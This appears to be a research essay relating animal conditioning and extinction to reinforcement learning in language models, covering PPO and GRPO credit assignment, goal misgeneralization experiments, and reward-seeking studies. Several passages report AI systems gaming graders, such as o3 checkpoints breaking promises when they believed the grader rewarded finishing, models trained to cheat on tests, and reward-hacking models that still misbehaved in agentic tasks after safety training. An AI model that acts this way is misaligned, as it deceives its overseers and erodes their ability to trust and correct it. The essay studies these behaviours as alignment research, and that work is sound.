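The fourth case involves a reward model, a network that developers train, often on human preferences, to score another model's output. If the reward model scores individual steps and gives points for testing, then testing is a primary reinforcer for the policy, since it needs no pairing with any other reward. Withholding the reward for a working program would not put testing on extinction, because the policy would still receive points for testing. This looks similar to Rigoli's acquired ends, except that the rat itself has learned to want the cue, whereas the score comes from outside the policy, which may contain no representation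 of it.

### Distance depends on the algorithm

With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, of its full amount, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004. An early step in a long answer would therefore gain almost nothing from the final reward. But Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that developers commonly set the discount to 1 when training language models on human feedback, which removes the decline.

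A second setting, λ, can bring back the decay of reward with distance. PPO strengthens an action according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. To calculate the advantage, PPO adds up the errors δ from that step onward, multiplying each error by λ once for every step it lies in the future. Yuan and colleagues show that the final reward therefore shrinks by a factor of λ at every token as it is passed back. With the common setting of 0.95, only 0.6 percent of the reward is left after 100 tokens.

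However, changes in the value estimate can still reinforce the early token. *TPPO* (2026) works out the case where λ is 0. With no discount and no intermediate reward, the advantage of every step but the last is then V(s′) − V(s), the change in estimated value. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success as 0.3 before the model runs its tests and 0.6 afterward. Testing then gets an advantage of +0.3, whatever happens later. This is the closest these algorithms come to the way the change to green reinforces pecks at red. As in delay reduction, the reinforcement depends on how much the new state improves on the old one.

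With λ at 1, testing instead gets 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 if the program works and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 if it fails. If the critic's estimates are right, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.3, the same as before. A low λ relies on an accurate critic, while a high λ lets chance in all the later steps affect the credit each step gets. With a low λ, value can also take many updates to pass back through thousands of tokens, just as red gained nothing until the third run of the three-color chain. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend setting λ to 1 for training the critic, even if the policy uses a lower λ.

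Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, works without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward r. The advantage of an answer is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the usual version, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the advantage has no built-in decline with distance from the reward.

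This is a crude way to assign credit. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call early in a task gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) makes the same criticism and argues for better critics. But a shared score can still single out useful steps if the model makes enough attempts. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, each step gets +1.73 in a correct answer and −0.58 in a wrong one. If all eight answers begin by restating the question, that step's total is about zero. If both correct answers and only one wrong answer include testing, testing gets about +2.9. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that this cancellation gives individual tokens credit even though the reward applies to the whole answer. The sums are only approximate, because the same step can affect the weights differently when it follows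 different text.

Under GRPO, how far back reinforcement reaches depends on how closely each step correlates with success. Early steps may still be harder to learn, because more can go wrong after them and weaken that correlation. Pigeons respond weakly in the first links of a chain for a different reason, probably because they have just eaten and the stimulus signals that food is far off. The pigeon results are therefore a poor reason to expect a network to neglect its early steps.

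### What happens when all reward stops

Suppose the developers switch off the reward but continue training. Every answer now scores 0, the group mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a group with identical rewards gives no learning signal, and this is just as true when every answer is correct:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
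|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The last row resembles the learning rule for animals, in which a fully expected reward produces no learning, but the first row does not. Under that rule, a cue loses value when food is withheld because the animal gets less food than it expected from the cue. GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group and keeps no record of earlier rewards, so removing the reward creates no such shortfall and does not weaken the old behavior.

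A learned value estimate would fall with each unrewarded answer, as a cue's value does under the learning rule. In the simplest case, the policy does not change on average, even though every answer now earns less reward than the critic predicted.

Suppose the model runs tests 90 percent of the time and skips them 10 percent of the time. The reward is 0 either way and the critic still predicts 0.8, so both choices have an advantage of −0.8. A negative advantage makes the choice the model just made less probable, and the update is larger for a rare choice than for a common one. The table shows the effect on the log odds of testing, with a learning rate of 1.

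| Choice | How often | Push each time | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 90% | −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08 | −0.072 |
| Skip tests | 10% | −0.8 × −0.9 = +0.72 | +0.072 |

The two contributions cancel. Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that the critic's errors do not bias the policy's updates, but this can be relied on only when λ is 1. With a lower λ, value estimates also substitute for later rewards. The critic would then lower its estimates fastest for the states the model visits most, so a rarely tried alternative could keep an outdated high estimate and draw the policy away from its old behavior. Whether λ is 1 or lower, chance can also move the policy because each update uses a limited number of answers.

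Some agents have no separate policy and take the action with the highest value estimate. Their behavior should change once the estimate for the old action falls below the estimate for another action, which is closer to what happens in a rat.

### Costs, penalties and further training

Responding during extinction also takes effort for animals, and a similar penalty changes the result for GRPO. Suppose the reward stays off, each answer that includes testing loses 0.1 points, and six of the eight answers include it. These six get an advantage of −0.58 and the other two get +1.73, so testing becomes less probable. A penalty of 0.001 would give almost the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. A penalty too small to matter while the reward was on could therefore weaken the behavior quickly once the reward is gone.

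Many training runs also penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. GRPO applies it directly in the loss that training minimizes, separately from the reward (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so it still acts when every advantage is zero. Without reward to oppose it, the penalty should pull the policy back toward the reference.

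The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model, so it would weaken a tendency to test that reinforcement learning created, but a tendency the reference model already had would survive. This decline can look like extinction, but it does not come from a missing reward. The penalty can also bring back behavior that reinforcement learning had suppressed.

Further training on other tasks can strengthen or weaken the old behavior, even if nobody rewards or penalizes it directly, because the tasks share weights. Knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict which will happen.

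### Fixed weights and changing contexts

A model whose weights stay fixed after training undergoes no extinction. It could run useless tests in a million separate conversations and be just as likely to run them in the next. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes agents with a training cutoff, which afterward only select actions, from continual learners such as people, who act and learn at the same time. A rat in an extinction test is a continual learner, so the decline in its responding is a poor guide to the behavior of a model with fixed weights.

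Such a model can still adapt within its context, the text it is currently processing. A comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argues that any intelligent policy must be able to learn this way while it runs, without changes to its weights. If a testing tool fails three times in a row, the model may stop using it for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation without that record, it will probably try the tool again. This resembles renewal, but it happens simply because the evidence that the tool was broken is no longer in the context.

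### Does reward become the goal?

Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have argued that reinforcement shapes useful heuristics without making reward the goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts away trash. Training strengthens routines such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes this strengthening, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training rewarded steps toward putting away trash, not toward getting the button pressed.

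Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He argues that trained agents will probably not become reward optimizers, partly because training can strengthen only what the agent does. Mathematical proofs that an agent will find the most rewarding policy assume very thorough exploration, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, including PPO.

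Quintin Pope and Turner extended the idea to people in their shard theory. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it, a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. A shard resembles a conditioned reinforcer with value of its own if it makes the person seek an outcome, or a habit if it just triggers an action.

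Several alignment researchers objected in the comments on Turner's essay. Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands its situation will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor the former over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially plausible when reward regularly differs a little from success at the task. For example, if people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent that already likes completing the task, and understands its own training, might avoid the experiences that would teach it to prefer reward, though he was willing to claim only that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

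Wei Dai suggested that the change could begin with an agent that can see its reward as a number. The agent might become curious about the number and consider trying to increase it, and training would then strengthen that choice. Pope answered that training cannot strengthen a choice the agent never makes, and Matthew Gray replied that trying it once might be enough. The disagreement is partly about how much an agent explores, so the answer could differ between systems.

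Richard Ngo's objection to Turner bears most directly on conditioned reinforcement. Turner accepts that agents may think about reward and seek it as a means to other ends. Ngo replied that if agents come to value reward strongly as a means, they could plausibly come to value it as an end too, unless the two kinds of value arise through very different processes. Parkinson's experiment offers some support for this, since rats worked for a cue after the food paired with it had lost its appeal. But the result also supports Turner, who expects agents to pursue things that accompanied reward in the past, as the cue had.

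The variety of training also matters. Every task could strengthen a general tendency to work out what earns reward, but only tidying strengthens a heuristic for tidying rooms. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at first. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as pursuing what a grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, a broader concept than Turner's reward optimizer.

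In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner maintains that finding an unintended solution to a task is different from pursuing reward for its own sake, but he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

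Shard theory may also neglect important top-down influences on what people value. ErisApprentice (2024) makes this criticism in *Shard Theory*, but finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning. Slides by de Font Reaulx give the example of a person who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less without any new reward or punishment. The slides propose that reward is evidence about what is valuable, and that reasoning can revise the conclusion drawn from it.

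### Predictions that rest on the animal work

The predictions about discounting, group comparisons and fixed weights follow from how the algorithms work. The next three are inferences from animals and could easily be wrong for networks:

- **Persistence after occasional success.** A model that trained with a tool that worked half the time should retry it longer within a conversation than a model whose tool always worked. This rests on the partial reinforcement extinction effect, but only on the explanation that a change is harder to notice, not on Amsel's frustration theory.
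- **Return in a new setting.** If later training suppresses a behavior in one kind of task, the behavior may reappear in another. Renewal in animals suggests this, because extinction there seems to add learning that is specific to a setting. A network may not store suppression in the same way, and further training could instead change the original behavior everywhere.
- **Useless steps after long practice.** A model that has run tests in thousands of training tasks may go on running them after a user explains that they no longer show anything. Habits in overtrained rats suggest this, but practice does not reliably produce habits even in people. Language models also train on following instructions, which could make them more sensitive to such an explanation than a rat is to a change in its food.

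## Evidence on learned means and heuristics in trained networks

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a maze game to test whether a network would come to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so a key plays roughly the same role as the green light in the pigeon's chain.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

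Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the game and used PPO to train a network on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The network's weights did not change during the test.

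The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys earned nothing and fetching them delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally it headed for the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already held, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned behavior as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They do not count the surplus keys, so it is hard to judge how strong the tendency was.

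A network can evidently keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful, but the experiment does not show that the keys had value of their own, because training gave the agent no reason to distinguish useful keys from useless ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point with a later version of the game, which has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. The paper compares the true goal with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. With 3 keys, an agent pursuing the proxy would collect keys somewhat too early but would still open chests. With 10 keys, it would make long detours for keys it could not use.

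Conditioned reinforcement could explain how the keys came to attract the agent. With Langosco's settings (a discount of 0.999 and λ of 0.95), opening a chest 50 steps after picking up a key passes only about 7 percent of the reward directly back to the pickup. Most of the credit for picking up the key would have to come from the critic, whose estimate should jump when the agent gets a key in a maze with many chests. But Langosco and colleagues did not measure the critic's response to keys, so this remains a guess.

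The agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys look more like sign-tracking than planning. An agent that sought keys to open chests would have no reason to try to reach a picture of a key it already had. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so it could not learn during an episode that the attempt was failing.

The same researchers also compared the critic with the policy in another game, CoinRun. During training, a coin worth 10 points was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic's estimates were also high there, whether or not a coin was visible, and they were highest just before the end wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to seek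 the wall that the critic had learned to value. A high value estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a trained policy will pursue.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. Including such levels is a way to prevent the wrong goal from forming, but the result does not show how quickly they would remove a goal that had already formed. The surplus-key habit might be slow to remove, because a 50-step detour reduces the discounted value of the remaining chests by only about 5 percent.

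### A reward for getting halfway

The rewards in these games were correct, and the agents learned to pursue something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze a different problem, in which the reward itself pays for the means. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the next state with probability ε, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
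- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. Choosing "move" always takes the agent to the terminal goal, and choosing "stay" keeps it in place.
- At the terminal goal, the agent gets a large reward, M, and then returns to the common state.

Marklund and colleagues set ε = 1/15 and M = 20 in the example. With these values, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, or 17 in all. Its average reward per step is (−1 + 20) / 17 = 1.12. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

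Now suppose that a learned reward model stands in for the true reward and gets only the instrumental goal wrong.

| Modeled reward at the instrumental goal | Average modeled reward from always moving | Average modeled reward from staying there | True average reward of the better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | 1.5 | −1 |

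Staying scores better once the reward at the instrumental goal exceeds εM / (1 + ε), which is 1.25 here, or a sixteenth of the reward at the terminal goal. The agent can collect this small reward at every step, but the large one only once every 17 steps on average. If the common state is harder to leave, an even smaller error is enough. With ε at 1/100, the threshold falls to about 0.2. Marklund and colleagues also discuss a reward of M/20, which makes staying the better choice whenever ε is below 1/19.

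A reward model that learns from people's choices could easily make this kind of error, because people often choose a situation for what it leads to. In the example with ε = 1/15, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state to an agent that acts well afterwards, and the terminal goal is worth 18.9 more. Someone who chose on this basis would rate the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1, almost as highly as the terminal goal.

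Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people choose this way, a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons between single steps will learn these values instead. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. In this example, mixing just 13 percent value with 87 percent true reward is enough to make staying the better choice under the reward model.

In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

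We should not expect extinction here, because a means that the reward model rewards is like food. If the terminal goal stopped giving reward, an agent at the instrumental goal would still get 1.5 points per step from the reward model. It would not encounter the change, because it never goes to the terminal goal. Its persistence would not be evidence of how long a conditioned reinforcer lasts without primary reward.

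A critic's high value estimate reinforces reaching the instrumental goal but not staying there. The estimate rises when the agent arrives and does not rise again if it stays, while the true reward subtracts a point for each step spent there. A good critic therefore keeps the agent moving. Treating the estimate as reward, by contrast, repeatedly rewards the agent for progress it has already made.

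### Strategies that work in every environment

In a chain, reach means the number of steps between a cue and the reward. For a network, the number of kinds of task a learned strategy covers also matters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, discussed earlier, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which suggests that diversity is one such pressure.

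Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all come from one game, a trick that works only in that game can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 100 games, each game's own trick can be reinforced only 100 times, while a strategy that works in every game can still be reinforced 10,000 times. In the toy model, the boundary between local skills and reward-seeking is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the diversity of training by a roughly constant factor.

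A trait can become more common during training without ever having been a means to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy with GRPO, using rewards that depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait had no effect on reward but became more common because it tended to accompany good actions. The study predicted these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads from its correlation with reproductive success.

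Working out what a grader rewards may be a more general strategy than gathering resources, because a grader scores every attempt and knowing what it rewards can help in nearly all of them. Money, computing power and access help with many goals, but training reinforces gathering them only if doing so improves the score, and it often can't in a short task that ends before the agent has used them. Resources also take different forms in different tasks. Keys became attractive in Langosco's mazes under unusually favorable conditions, because they always looked alike and each one could open a chest before the episode ended.

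This argument does not show that reward-seeking will beat every other general strategy. Careful reading and checking for mistakes also help in most tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. Several motivations could meet this condition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of such motivations, with no special advantage over the others.

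### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend usually acts the same as one whose goal is a high score. To distinguish these goals, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and the leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an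 explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 other coding evaluations, the researchers used invented documents to give models beliefs about harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average, the models sided with the grader more often as the run progressed. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any invented document.

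Directly training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. The model, its training or the details of the replication could explain the failure. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

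Adams's rats became less sensitive to the devaluation of a food after extended training, whereas o3 became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader. The manipulations differ because the documents changed what would earn approval without changing how attractive approval was. Even so, a model that only repeated well-practiced responses should not have changed its behavior so much. This counts against the prediction that long practice will generally make a network's behavior rigid, although a model could still run useless tests out of habit while remaining sensitive to beliefs about its grader.

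The experiment also does not show that approval had become an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights, and their method cannot distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. A drive for resources could in principle cause this kind of approval-seeking.

Reward-seeking could be durable for a reason that has no close parallel in extinction. If developers change what they reward, a reward-seeker that notices will change its behavior and keep getting high scores, so training will continue to reinforce reward-seeking even as the old behavior disappears.

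### What remains after the rewarded goal changes

The best evidence on durability comes from networks that learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second, in most cases with a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

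Brown and Young then tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the other pairs.

Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second goal did not share them. A feature that both goals shared became more attractive than if it had appeared only in the second. The second goal's other feature gained much less attraction than it would have without the shared feature, as in blocking.

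The full learning rule from the first section predicts all three results. Suppose an agent learns to reach a red cross and then a black cross, and the color and shape gain value at the same rate until their combined value is 1.

| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross as well | Final value if the black cross came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cross shape | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
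| Black | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Red keeps its value, the cross shape gains more, and black gains only half of what it would have gained with a new shape. Brown and Young found that the order also matters. They based their predictive model partly on Rescorla's work, though its equations describe a policy improving its reward. The equal learning rates in the table are a simplification, since shape usually mattered more than color in their agents, and black mattered least. Langosco and colleagues found that color mattered more than shape in one maze experiment, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

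This persistence is not evidence of resistance to extinction, because these agents' second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents never reached the old object and found it unrewarded. The rule leaves red at 0.5 for the same reason. In a comparable animal experiment, the experimenter would pair a light with food, remove the light while training the animal with a tone, and then bring the light back.

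Behaviors that are absent from training may also persist in larger models. In the simple policy in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could not increase or decrease if no action displayed it. A neural network shares weights between tasks, so training can still change an absent behavior, but the values in Brown and Young's agents persisted through 3 million training steps with shared weights.

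A closer test of extinction would put the old goal in the second-stage mazes as an unrewarded object. Brown and Young trained 190 more agents with extra, unrewarded objects in some mazes, but left these agents out of their analysis of persistence. The proposed test would still combine the missing reward with a penalty, since the agent would lose 0.1 for every step toward the old object. To measure durability as in the animal experiments, one would count how many times an agent reached the old object without reward before its preference disappeared.

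### Suppression in one setting

Experiments with language models come closer to renewal in animals. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where they acted as agents.

This has the same outline as a renewal experiment, with training in one setting, suppression in a second and a test in a setting similar to the first. Unlike extinction in those experiments, the safety training rewarded good behavior instead of only withholding reward for bad behavior. The result supports the prediction that suppression can be specific to a setting. It does not show whether the network stored a separate inhibition, as animals seem to, or the later training failed to affect the weights that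 mattered for agentic tasks.

Reward-seeking is another possible explanation. A model may learn that a certain kind of conversation calls for good behavior without becoming less willing to misbehave where it expects a different grader. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. An experimenter could test this explanation by changing only the model's beliefs about the grader in the agentic setting. If the misbehavior changed with those beliefs, it would be closer to goal-directed action than to a response that had escaped extinction.

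### Tests that would resemble extinction more closely

None of these experiments removed all reward and then continued training. An experimenter could do this by training a key-collecting agent further in mazes with keys but no chests. With no reward and no penalties, GRPO should leave the key-collecting unchanged, while an agent that chose actions by their estimated value should gradually stop collecting keys.

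Testing the effect of occasional reward also requires a separate experiment. One group of models could train with a tool that always worked and another with a tool that worked half the time, with the same number of successes in each group. The experimenter would then fix the weights, break the tool and count each model's attempts to use it in a single conversation. More attempts by the second group would resemble the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Starting a new conversation would show whether any decline in attempts lasted only while the failures remained in the context.
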